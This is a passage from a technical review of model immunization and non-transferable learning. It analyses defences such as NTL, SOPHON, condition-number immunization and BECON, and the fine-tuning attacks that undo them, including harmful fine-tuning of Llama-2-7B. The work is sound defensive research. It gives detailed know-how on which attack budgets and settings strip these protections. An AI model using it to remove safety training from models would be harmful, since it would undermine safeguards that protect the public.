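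where $\Theta$ is a quantity like $V$ that uses fourth powers and so grows when the features have extreme outliers. Everything inside the large brackets shrinks as $m$ grows, and only $4 \tilde V$ remains. Variance in directions that do not separate the classes enters through $V$ and makes the attacker need more labels, but has no effect on the limit. The distance from the source domain appears nowhere in the bound.

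For the original two-coordinate example, $\tilde V$ is 0.0625 and $V$ is 0.25. The bound on the error is 42% with ten examples per class and 27% with a hundred, and it approaches 25% as the number of examples grows, while the actual error approaches 2.3%. The bound is much higher because it holds for noise of any shape, and Luthra and his co-authors prove that the factor of 4 cannot be lowered without an assumption about the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the best accuracy is $\Phi\big(1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula gives the 97.7% and 57.9% above.

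The theorem guarantees that an attacker with enough labels will succeed when $\tilde V$ is small, but a defender cannot take a large $\tilde V$ as proof that the attack will fail. The target classes might still be easy to separate with a different linear boundary or a curved one.

Ordinary encoders make this easy for the attacker. Luthra and colleagues trained several image encoders without labels and tracked $V$ and $\tilde V$. $\tilde V$ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while $V$ fell only modestly and at times rose. Under normally distributed noise, the fall in $\tilde V$ would raise the best possible accuracy on a pair of classes from between 64% and 76% to between 92% and 99.8%. In a separate experiment on artificial images, they labelled the same pictures by colour, background, shape and size. During training, the directions that separated the classes under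 one labelling became nearly perpendicular to those under the others. The two-cluster example has the same geometry, since the source head uses only one axis and the target classes differ along another.

### Refitting the head when nobody has defended the model

Detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs provide a test case in which nobody trained the model to fail. They often fail on images from generators or websites that were missing from their training data. *FiSeR* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the encoder or the head caused these failures.

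They trained several detectors on one collection, WildFake, and tested them on others. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that it ranks a random synthetic image as more likely to be fake than a random photograph, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They then froze each encoder and fitted a new head, a support vector machine, to a few labelled images from the new collection. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five random draws of the labelled images. Chameleon contains highly realistic synthetic images, AIGIBench includes pictures from social media, and Community Forensics covers thousands of generators.

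| Detector and test collection | Old head | 5 labels per class | 10 per class | 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Chameleon | 63.7 | 75.8 | 92.4 | 94.3 |
| CLIPDetection, Chameleon | 60.8 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| UniFD, Chameleon | 62.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50, AIGIBench | 69.7 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| LGrad, Community Forensics | 86.5 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 78.6 |
| FreqNet, Community Forensics | 74.8 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 67.7 |

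Twenty labelled images in total were enough to raise the ResNet-50 detector's score on Chameleon from slightly better than guessing to 92.4. Across twelve existing detectors, ten labels per class raised the average score by 17.4 points on Chameleon and 10.6 on AIGIBench. The encoders had kept most of the information the task needed, but the old heads had put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

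The last two rows show the opposite pattern. The old LGrad head, trained on a large collection, still worked fairly well on Community Forensics, and a replacement fitted to 40 images did not match it. The scores rise with each increase in labels, which suggests that the replacement had too few, although a low ceiling could also contribute. An attacker with only a few labels may therefore do better by keeping the old head, and this seems to happen quite often for an ordinary model under a mild shift.

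Two features of the experiment favor the refitted heads. Zhang and colleagues used the highest-scoring intermediate layer for each detector, so the improvement includes a search over layers as well as a new head. Their support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries, which a linear head cannot. When they compared types of head on AIGIBench with ten labels per class, a linear head on the ResNet-50 detector averaged 59.1, below the old head's 69.7, and the results varied widely between draws. Averaged over six detectors, however, all four types scored similarly, from 83.3 for a nearest-average rule to 87.8 for the support vector machine, with linear heads at 86.1.

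They also tried to predict the outcome without fitting a head. For each image in the new collection, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in feature space had the same origin, then rescaled the average so that random mixing gives zero. This score correlated at 0.94 with the AUROC after refitting on twenty labels per class. Because the score is computed from the target images alone, the correlation gives some support to the idea that recovery depends on structure inside the target domain. However, it comes from models that no one had tried to protect, and a defence could break it.

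### Retraining attacks in NTLBench

NTLBench repeats the experiment on models deliberately designed to fail on the target domain. It pairs the domains within a dataset, trains on one (the source), blocks the other (the target), and averages the results over the pairs. The benchmark supports more than 116 pairs in nine datasets, but the published attack results all come from CIFAR and STL. Hong and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training set and up to 50 epochs.

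The table shows the four standard attacks on labelled target data. The "head only" attack trains just the last layer. Each cell gives source accuracy and then target accuracy, in per cent. Guessing would score 10%.

| Defence | Before attack | Head only, from old head | Head only, from random head | All weights, from old head | All weights, from random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.2 / 10.2 | 33.9 / 9.6 | 13.9 / 17.6 | 23.9 / 37.8 |
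| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 38.0 / 10.6 | 30.2 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 8.8 | 13.3 / 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.1 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 9.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 19.0 / 10.4 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 70.5 / 24.5 | 21.6 / 16.8 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 59.0 / 68.5 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 78.6 / 11.0 | 21.8 / 12.1 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 41.2 / 53.1 |

Training the head alone barely improved target accuracy. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for CUPI-domain. With every other defence, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value or fell. The result was the opposite with the image detectors, and Ding and colleagues also found that a new head recovered nearly all the target accuracy for CUTI-domain on digits.

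One possible reason is that these defences blurred the target classes in the features that reach the last layer, so the ceiling is close to 10%. Several of the losses penalise correct target predictions, and mapping every target image to nearly the same point is an easy way to lower them. The standard VGG design has two other fully connected layers before the last one. An attack that trains only the last layer leaves both as the defender trained them, and the classes may still be distinct further back in the network.

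The other possibility is that training stopped before it reached the ceiling, which certainly happened in one of the two SOPHON runs. The defender's own head scored 24.8% on the target, so the frozen features allow at least that much, but the head that started from random weights ended at only 16.8%. On a convex loss, two well-tuned runs with the same data should finish with nearly the same predictions wherever they start. The head-only columns are therefore lower limits on the accuracy the features allow. Training the head until the loss stops falling, with a sweep of learning rates, would show whether the ceiling is low.

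Training all the weights worked much better. The next table gives the results as recovery fractions, with the unprotected model's 65.7% target accuracy as the reference. A negative value means the attack made the model worse. The last column uses the highest target accuracy from any of the benchmark's 15 attacks, including those that use no target labels.

| Defence | Head only, better of two | All weights, from old head | All weights, from random head | Any attack |
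|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| CUTI-domain | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| H-NTL | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| SOPHON | −0.01 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| CUPI-domain | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Against labelled fine-tuning, only CUTI-domain and NTL kept half or more of their effect. The result for H-NTL depended heavily on the starting head. From the old head, the attack restored 78% of the lost accuracy and barely changed source accuracy, leaving the attacker with a model usable on both domains. From a random head, the same attack seems to have stalled, ending at 19.0% on the source and 10.4% on the target, almost exactly where training the head alone had ended. For NTL, the attack did better from the random head, by 20 points. A tester who tried only one starting head would have considerably overestimated the strength of one of these two methods.

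The results without target labels cast more doubt on the two defences that did best. Hong et al. ran six methods that adapt a model to unlabelled pictures from a new domain. The most effective one raised NTL's target accuracy to 52.8% and CUTI-domain's to 63.8%, with CUTI-domain's source accuracy still at 76.1%. An attacker with labels can ignore them and use the same method, so having labels should never make an attack weaker. The 15.9% for CUTI-domain therefore looks like the product of a failed training run. The encoder evidently needed little further training to handle the target well. Fine-tuning on source data alone can also weaken the barrier. In *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile*, Hong et al. report target improvements of up to 72% from a method that uses 10% of the source data. In NTLBench, that method brought the five defences to between 44.3% and 63.7%.

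Under the strongest attack on each method, NTL retains about a quarter of its effect, and the others each retain less than a tenth. The benchmark used small attack budgets, so NTL may retain less under larger ones.

SOPHON's result is the most surprising, because SOPHON is the only one of the five methods designed to withstand fine-tuning on the target. Deng and colleagues tested it on image classification and image generation, with seven restricted tasks and six network architectures. They report that fine-tuning a protected model takes about as much effort as training from scratch, or more, under three fine-tuning methods, five optimizers and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. But in NTLBench, SOPHON finished with the highest target accuracy of the five.

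The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. Deng and colleagues compare the attacker with someone who trains a new network, a baseline that NTLBench lacks. If a VGG-13 trained from random weights on the same pictures also reached about 73%, SOPHON would have met the standard Deng and colleagues set for it. The settings also differ, because SOPHON was meant for restricted tasks whose classes differ from the original task's, whereas CIFAR and STL share their labels. Whatever the encoder keeps for recognizing source classes is therefore likely to help with the same classes on the target.

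The SOPHON model in the benchmark was also a weak example of the method. Before any attack, its source accuracy was 18.7 points lower than with ordinary training, and it still scored 24.8% on the target. Both figures were the worst among the five defences. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs extremely many training epochs, so a run longer than their 50 might have produced a more resistant model. They add that defences of this kind may still fail against forms of fine-tuning they were not trained to resist.

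## How feature geometry sets the number of training steps

A frozen encoder limits the accuracy of any new head, but reaching that limit can take one gradient step or many thousands, depending largely on how much the target features vary in each direction. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the features vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. Some defences therefore stretch the target features in a few directions and flatten them in others.

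### Counting steps for a linear head

The calculation is simplest for a head with one output and squared error as its loss. For features $z_i$ and numerical labels $y_i$,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot z_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Hessian of a loss is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For this loss it is

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

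which is the covariance matrix of the features if they average zero. The labels and the weights do not appear in it, so the encoder and the target inputs determine the curvature before the attacker takes a single step.

Let $w^*$ be the best head. The gradient is $H(w - w^*)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - \eta H)(w_t - w^*).$$

Along each eigenvector of $H$, the curvature equals the variance $\lambda$ of the features in that direction, and every step multiplies the weight error in that direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. A larger $\eta$ speeds up the slow directions, but once it exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the error in the direction of largest variance grows with every step. A safe choice is $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$. The slowest direction then keeps a fraction

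$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t$$

of its initial error after $t$ steps, where $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number. Bringing this fraction down to 1% takes $\ln 100 / (-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa))$ steps, or roughly $4.6\,\kappa$. That is about 44 steps for $\kappa = 10$ and about 4,603 for $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

### Where the label signal lies

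The number of training steps the attacker needs depends on both the condition number and whether the labels depend on the slow direction. In the following two cases, there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.001, so $\kappa = 1{,}000$, and the attacker starts from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 1$. The labels have a variance of 1 in both cases, and the initial loss is 0.5.

If the labels equal the first feature, one step fits them exactly, since $1 - \eta\lambda = 0$ in that direction. If the labels are a multiple of the second feature, the best weight is 31.6. Each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so the weight takes 4,603 steps to come within 1% of its best value.

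Most tasks would fall somewhere in between. The loss depends on the square of the weight error, so it falls about twice as fast:

$$L(w_t) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \lambda_j \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^{2t} (w_j^*)^2.$$

The table applies this formula to different mixtures of the two signals, all with $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

| Share of label variance from the high-variance feature | Steps to remove 90% of the loss | Steps to remove 99% |
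|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1,151 |
| 50% | 805 | 1,956 |
| 0% | 1,151 | 2,302 |

To slow the attacker down, a defender therefore has to put the label signal itself in the low-variance directions. An attacker who accepts a rough fit may still succeed quickly if a small share of the signal remains in higher-variance directions.

Classification can also recover much sooner than the weights do, because a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. Suppose the labels are $-1$ and $+1$ for two equally common classes, the low-variance feature is an exact multiple of the label, and the high-variance feature is normally distributed noise. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the noise will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03 with the labels. The head learns this false pattern in its first step, then learns the real one slowly. Accuracy on new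 examples is about 51% after one step, 83% after 30 and 97.5% after 60, when the loss is still at 89% of its initial value. The thousands of steps implied by $\kappa$ are therefore a better estimate for predicting a quantity than for recovering a classifier.

Rescaling the features so that they vary by similar amounts in every direction can remove the extra training steps that uneven variation causes. This is a form of what numerical analysts call preconditioning.

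### Immunizing an encoder against a new head

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Amber Zheng, Cedar Site Bai and colleagues use the number of training steps as a defence. They consider a linear encoder, a square matrix $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into features $\theta^\top x$. If $K$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs for a task, the Hessian for a new head on that task is $\theta^\top K \theta$. The source and target tasks share the encoder but have different inputs, so one $\theta$ can give their Hessians very different condition numbers.

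An immunized encoder has to meet three conditions:

- On the target task, $\kappa$ is much larger with the encoder's features than with the raw inputs.
- On the source task, $\kappa$ is no larger with the encoder's features than with the raw inputs.
- The model still performs about as well on the source task.

For example, suppose the source inputs have variances of 100 and 1 along two axes, and the target inputs have variances of 1 and 100 along the same axes, so both tasks start with $\kappa = 100$. An encoder that divides the first coordinate by 10 changes the source variances to 1 and 1 and the target variances to 0.01 and 100. The source task now has $\kappa = 1$, and a new source head trains in one step. The target task now has $\kappa = 10{,}000$, which raises the number of steps in its slowest direction from about 460 to about 46,000.

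Zheng and colleagues relate the strength of the effect to the angles between the main directions of the two datasets. They claim that no encoder can achieve both aims when these directions are perfectly aligned and in the same order of variance. That seems too broad. With source variances of 100 and 1 and target variances of 4 and 1, one encoder can lower the source $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 and raise the target $\kappa$ from 4 to 25. Immunization is impossible when the two covariance matrices are proportional, because every encoder then gives both tasks the same condition number.

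An invertible linear encoder always satisfies the third condition, because a new head can undo whatever the encoder did. For the same reason, an attacker can train a linear head on the immunized features to make any prediction that a linear head could make from the raw target inputs. Immunization in this sense therefore leaves the attacker's best achievable performance unchanged and can only delay recovery.

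### The two regularizers

To find such an encoder, Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary source loss. Write $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_k$ for the singular values of a Hessian, which are the same as its eigenvalues here, and $\overline{s^2}$ for the average of their squares. The terms are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_1^2 - \overline{s^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{s^2} - s_k^2}.$$

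Training lowers $R_{\text{well}}$ on the source Hessian and $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the target Hessian. $R_{\text{well}}$ reaches zero when all singular values are equal ($\kappa = 1$). A gradient step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ shrinks the smallest singular value and enlarges all the others, so $\kappa$ rises.

The value of $R_{\text{ill}}$ is a poor measure of progress. It is 4.04 when the two singular values are 1 and 0.1, and 4.00 when they are 1 and 0.001, even though $\kappa$ rises from 10 to 1,000. Zheng and colleagues multiply each term's gradient by the inverse of the corresponding input covariance. They prove that a small enough step on either term alone then moves its condition number in the intended direction, provided that the relevant extreme singular value is unique. In practice, training combines both terms with the source loss, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for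 the combination.

The method requires target inputs but no target labels, so a defender can use it with pictures of the blocked kind without knowing which classes an attacker will want to distinguish. Without labels, however, the method cannot deliberately move the label signal into the slow directions. It makes some directions slow, and the delay depends on whether the attacker's task uses them.

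### Results on house prices and images

The first experiment used records of house sales with 79 input features. The source task was to predict the lot area of houses in some zoning categories, and the target task was to predict the sale price of houses in another category. The second experiment used 90 source-target pairs of two-class digit tasks from MNIST. Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The target tasks were to identify 196 car models (Stanford Cars) and to guess the country a picture came from (Country211).

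The table gives the factor by which immunization multiplied each condition number. The baseline is the raw inputs for the linear encoders and the original network for the other two. The last column is the relative immunization ratio, the target factor divided by the source factor. It is averaged over several runs, so it differs somewhat from the quotient of the two averages beside it.

| Encoder and target task | Factor on target $\kappa$ | Factor on source $\kappa$ | Relative immunization ratio |
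|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | 356 |
| Linear, MNIST digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 |
| ResNet-18, Stanford Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 |

The ratio makes the defence look stronger than it is. For house prices, the ratio of 356 is roughly 19 times 19, because the target task's $\kappa$ rose about nineteenfold and the source task's $\kappa$ fell by about the same factor. Only the rise in the target $\kappa$ affects the attacker, who needs about 19 times as many steps in the slowest direction. The source term is still useful, because training on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone multiplied the target $\kappa$ by 90 but also multiplied the source $\kappa$ by 72.

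For the linear house-price encoders, Zheng and colleagues also trained new heads and measured how far their weights were from the best ones. With the immunized encoder, the target head trained more slowly and the source head trained faster, as the theory predicts. The researchers chose the step size at every iteration to minimize the loss, so a badly chosen learning rate cannot explain the delay. This measurement is more convincing than the condition numbers, but weights can remain far from the best ones after the predictions have become useful.

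The results for deep networks have less theory behind them. ResNet-18 lost 5.9 points of ImageNet accuracy (from 68.2% to 62.4%), while its target $\kappa$ on the car task became only 2.4 times as large. The vision transformer's $\kappa$ increased by a larger factor, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about a point. The other methods in the comparison also raised its ImageNet accuracy in most cases, so further training on ImageNet may explain part of the gain.

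Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the condition numbers from random groups of 100 images because of memory limits. The encoders produce 512 and 768 features, but the Hessian from 100 images has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The estimates therefore leave out most directions in feature space, including some that an attacker with thousands of images could use.

They also trained new heads for the car task, and the heads on the immunized encoders had the lowest test accuracy among the methods compared. They interpret this as slower convergence, but with a nonlinear encoder, a lower maximum accuracy could produce the same result.

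The analysis assumes a linear encoder with as many outputs as inputs, squared error, and an attacker who trains only the head. If the attacker also trains the encoder, the Hessian changes during the attack, and the curvature of the whole network also matters.

### Why large gradients permit fast progress

The classical result behind condition-number immunization is an upper bound on the squared distance from the best weights:

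$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2.$$

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Quoc Nguyen and colleagues object that this inequality cannot show that an attack is slow. It gives a number of steps that is enough for the attacker, but no minimum. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, it guarantees that 4,603 steps reduce the squared distance to 1%. In the two-feature example, this reduction took one step when the labels followed the high-variance feature and only 2,302 when they followed the other one. Well-tuned gradient descent is therefore sure to be fast when $\kappa$ is low, but it may also be fast when $\kappa$ is high.

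The size of the gradient fills part of this gap. A small step lowers the loss by about $\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, so an attacker who starts where the harmful loss is steep makes quick progress at first, whatever $\kappa$ is. Let $\Delta_t$ be the loss after $t$ steps minus the lowest possible loss, and $g_t$ the gradient at that point. For a loss whose curvature always lies between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$,

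$$\lambda_{\min} \le \frac{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}{2 \Delta_t} \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

The two-feature example covers both extremes, with a condition number of 1,000 and an initial loss of 0.5 in each case. The first gradient has length 1 when one step is enough and about 0.03 when the attack takes thousands of steps. The fraction in the middle is then 1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, which are exactly the largest and smallest curvatures.

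Nguyen and colleagues build this into a pair of bounds. For a learning rate below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the remaining loss is at most

$$\Delta_t \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \Delta_0 + \frac{(\eta\lambda_{\max} - 1)^2}{2\lambda_{\max}} \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t-1-i} \lVert g_i \rVert^2.$$

If in addition $\kappa > 2$ and $\eta \ge 1/(\kappa\lambda_{\max})$, it is at least

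$$\Delta_t \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t} \Delta_0 - \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\lambda_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right) \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-1-i)} \lVert g_i \rVert^2.$$

A similar lower bound covers smaller learning rates. (The published theorem leaves the first gradient out of the sums. The proof requires it, and without it the lower bound would wrongly rule out the one-step fit.)

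The upper bound again guarantees that enough steps will succeed. When $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, its second term vanishes and the rest has the same rate as the classical result. Only the lower bound restricts the attacker. It stays high when $\kappa$ is large and the gradients are small, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that a defence needs both.

The lower bound is rather weak, though. In the fast version of the example, it is negative after one step, so it rules nothing out. In the slow version, it is 0.4975 after one step, close to the true loss of 0.4990, but it falls below zero after about 400 steps, when 45% of the loss remains. The bound is therefore too weak to prove the delay of more than 2,000 steps that the exact calculation gives.

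The bound also depends on every gradient along the attacker's path, but the defender controls only the starting point. For a linear head with a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$ or less, the gradients can only shrink, so the first one limits the size of the rest. In a large network, they can grow as soon as the weights leave the flat region. The proof assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction and plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Neither assumption holds for the language models in the experiments, so the theorem motivates the defence but does not prove that attacking these models takes a minimum number of training steps.

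### The plateau objective

BECON, the resulting method, tries to place a language model on a plateau of the harmful loss, where a training step achieves little. The defender simulates an attacker's step of fixed length $\rho$,

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\, \frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert},$$

where $L_H$ is the loss on harmful examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. The plateau term is

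$$L_{\text{plateau}} = \sum_i a_i \left[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})\right],$$

and the weights $a_i$ are largest for the examples whose loss changes most. With equal weights, the term is approximately $\rho \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert$, so lowering it makes the harmful gradient smaller.

Two more terms are meant to raise the condition number. Computing the Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model is impractical, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes one gradient per group. It then lowers the smallest squared gradient length and raises the largest. These two values bound the smallest and largest singular values of an approximate Hessian for the batch. At the usual batch size of 16 there are four groups, so the approximation has at most four nonzero singular values. In a check on one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model,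 the actual condition number rose during training.

A small harmful gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on refusals prevents this, and that the loss can be high despite a small gradient when $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny. Their measurements support this argument: before any attack, a classifier labeled 0.67% of the protected model's answers to malicious questions as harmful, compared with 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training.

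They tested the two parts separately in a fine-tuning service, where the attacker has less control than with open weights. The attacker used 1,000 training examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's harmful score (the share of its answers that were harmful) was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone, and 3.7% with both.

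Of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, this one is the least favourable to the condition-number terms, which by themselves appear nearly useless here. Across all twelve, the terms alone lowered the harmful score by 3.8 to 26.6 points, and in one case they did better than the full method. These reductions do not isolate the effect of curvature, because one of the terms directly shrinks the smallest harmful gradients. Nguyen and colleagues also adapted the method of Zheng and colleagues to Llama-2-7B. On all three datasets, the harmful score was 2 to 4 points higher than with ordinary safety training, which suggests that the method's success with linear encoders does not carry over easily.

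### Results by attack budget

In the open-weight tests, the attacker trained Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only. In one set of runs, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In the other, they varied the learning rate, apparently at five epochs, since the two sets of results agree there. The attacks used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. The table merges the two sets and sorts them by the product of epochs and learning rate. Booster is an earlier defence with a term much like the plateau term but no condition-number terms.

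| Epochs | Learning rate | Product ($\times 10^{-5}$) | BECON (%) | Booster (%) | TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 28.5 |
| 5 | $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 42.6 |
| 10 | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 50.6 |
| 20 | $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 27.5 | 24.3 | 54.5 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 25 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 56.1 |
| 50 | $10^{-5}$ | 50 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| 5 | $10^{-4}$ | 50 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
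| 100 | $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
| 5 | $10^{-3}$ | 500 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 54.9 |

The product of learning rate and training steps predicts the harmful score quite well. Fifty epochs at the lower rate and five epochs at ten times that rate gave BECON almost the same score. A linear head behaves similarly in a slow direction, where the remaining error is about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ and depends on learning rate and steps only through their product. The attackers used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the formula does not apply directly. Still, the pattern suggests that the defence mainly determines how far the weights have to move.

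BECON holds the score below 4% up to a product of 10, after which the score rises quickly. It reaches TAR's first score, about 28%, at roughly eight times TAR's product. The published sweep has no undefended model, so the step ratio against ordinary training is unknown. At the largest budgets all three defences end between 52% and 56%, and BECON has no consistent advantage over Booster at any budget. The condition-number terms therefore added little here, whatever they contributed in the fine-tuning service.

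These figures come from a single run per setting. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of the settings with three random seeds, BECON's scores had a standard deviation of less than 2 points. The scores of RepNoise, another defence in the comparison, varied by 15 to 20 points, and its apparent lead over BECON in those two settings disappeared or shrank to less than a point.

They also attacked all the weights of the BECON model, and its harmful score rose no higher than 5.9%. But the attacker had only 100 harmful examples and at most five epochs, or about 35 steps if the batch size was 16, as in most of the other experiments. The score had already climbed from 0.9% after the first epoch to 5.9% after the fifth. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) concludes more generally that immunized models can still learn harmful tasks when the attacker's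 training differs from what the defender assumed.

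## Defences designed for an attacker who retrains

Immunization by condition number shapes the loss around the released weights and relies on theory for the rest of the attack. Other defences account for the attacker's retraining while the defender trains the model. Some make the target classes hard for any head to separate, or refit an attacking head after each change to the encoder. Others run short attacks on a copy of the model, or train the model so that harmful training damages its general ability. The best-known examples date from 2024, and some of their claims have since been narrowed.

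### Mixing the target classes and pruning the network

As DSO's false labels showed, a model can misname target classes that it still separates well. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, point out that such a model still gives an attacker useful features. They keep the NTL outline, with a source loss and a capped target loss, and replace MMD with a Fisher discriminant score for the target domain:

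$$R_F = \gamma\,\frac{\sum_c \lVert \bar z_c - m \rVert}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert z_i - \bar z_c \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar z_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, $m$ is the average of those averages, and $\gamma$ is a weight. Training lowers the score by moving the class averages together or by spreading each class out.

The earlier two-cluster example shows the Fisher score's advantage over MMD. With averages instead of sums over examples and $\gamma = 1$, the score is 1.60 when the target classes are well separated and 0.16 when they are blurred. Shrinking the whole target cloud raised MMD without protecting anything, but it leaves the Fisher score at 1.60 because the gap between classes and the spread within them shrink by the same factor.

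However, a low score does not guarantee a low ceiling. If class A occupies two opposite corners of a square and class B the other two, both averages lie at the centre and the score is zero. Yet in the version of this arrangement described earlier, a head that combines two cuts is right about 96% of the time. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two classes of equal size, some encoder minimizes the score and makes the classes indistinguishable. They do this by pairing each image of one class with an image of the other and giving both the same features. But training could equally well end at the four-corner arrangement.

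Blurred features protect only a frozen encoder, so the method also sets most of the network's weights to zero. It keeps a second copy $Z$ of the weights $W$ and a running correction $U$, and repeats three updates:

1. Train $W$ on the full loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert W - Z + U \rVert^2$, which pulls $W$ towards $Z$.
2. Set $Z$ to $W + U$ with every entry moved towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and an entry of 0.004 becomes exactly zero.
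3. Add $W - Z$ to $U$, so that a lasting disagreement between the copies produces a stronger pull.

The updates stop when a chosen share of the weights are zero, by default up to 99%. The idea came from a trial in which heavy pruning made a digit classifier transfer less well, although light pruning sometimes made it transfer better. An attacker who fine-tunes every weight can give the zeroed ones new values. Even so, a network of mostly zeros may be a worse starting point than random weights, because standard initialization scales random weights so that signals pass through every layer.

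To measure this, Ding and colleagues plot target accuracy against the logarithm of the number of labelled examples, for the fine-tuned model and for a network trained from scratch. Their score is the area between the two curves, and a negative score means that fine-tuning the released model worked worse overall than training from scratch. They fine-tuned all the weights of VGG-11 networks for 30 epochs on 20 pairs of digit collections. The scores average 1.04 for NTL, 1.27 for CUTI-domain and −0.40 for pruning, with 16 of the 20 pruning scores below zero. Pruning did worst, with scores of 0.50 and 0.51, on transfer in either direction between photographed house numbers (SVHN) and synthetic digits, which look alike.

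They also attacked one pair, MNIST to USPS, with three learning rates and 10% of the target data. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Learning rate | NTL | CUTI-domain | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | $10^{-3}$ | 79 | 56 | 29 |
| All weights | $10^{-4}$ | 73 | 95 | 32 |
| All weights | $10^{-5}$ | 60 | 96 | 21 |
| Head only | $10^{-3}$ | 79 | 18 | 28 |
| Head only | $10^{-4}$ | 69 | 73 | 25 |
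| Head only | $10^{-5}$ | 26 | 7 | 13 |

For CUTI-domain, probing gave 7%, 18% or 73% depending only on the learning rate, which supports the suspicion that its low scores in NTLBench came from a poorly tuned attack. Pruning withstood the attack at every rate, but the attack was very short. USPS has 7,291 training images, so training on a tenth of them in batches of 256 takes three steps per epoch and about 90 steps in all. Low accuracy after so few steps may reflect a slow start, both for the pruned model and for the from-scratch networks trained on small samples. These results don't show how a pruned model responds to thousands of well-tuned steps.

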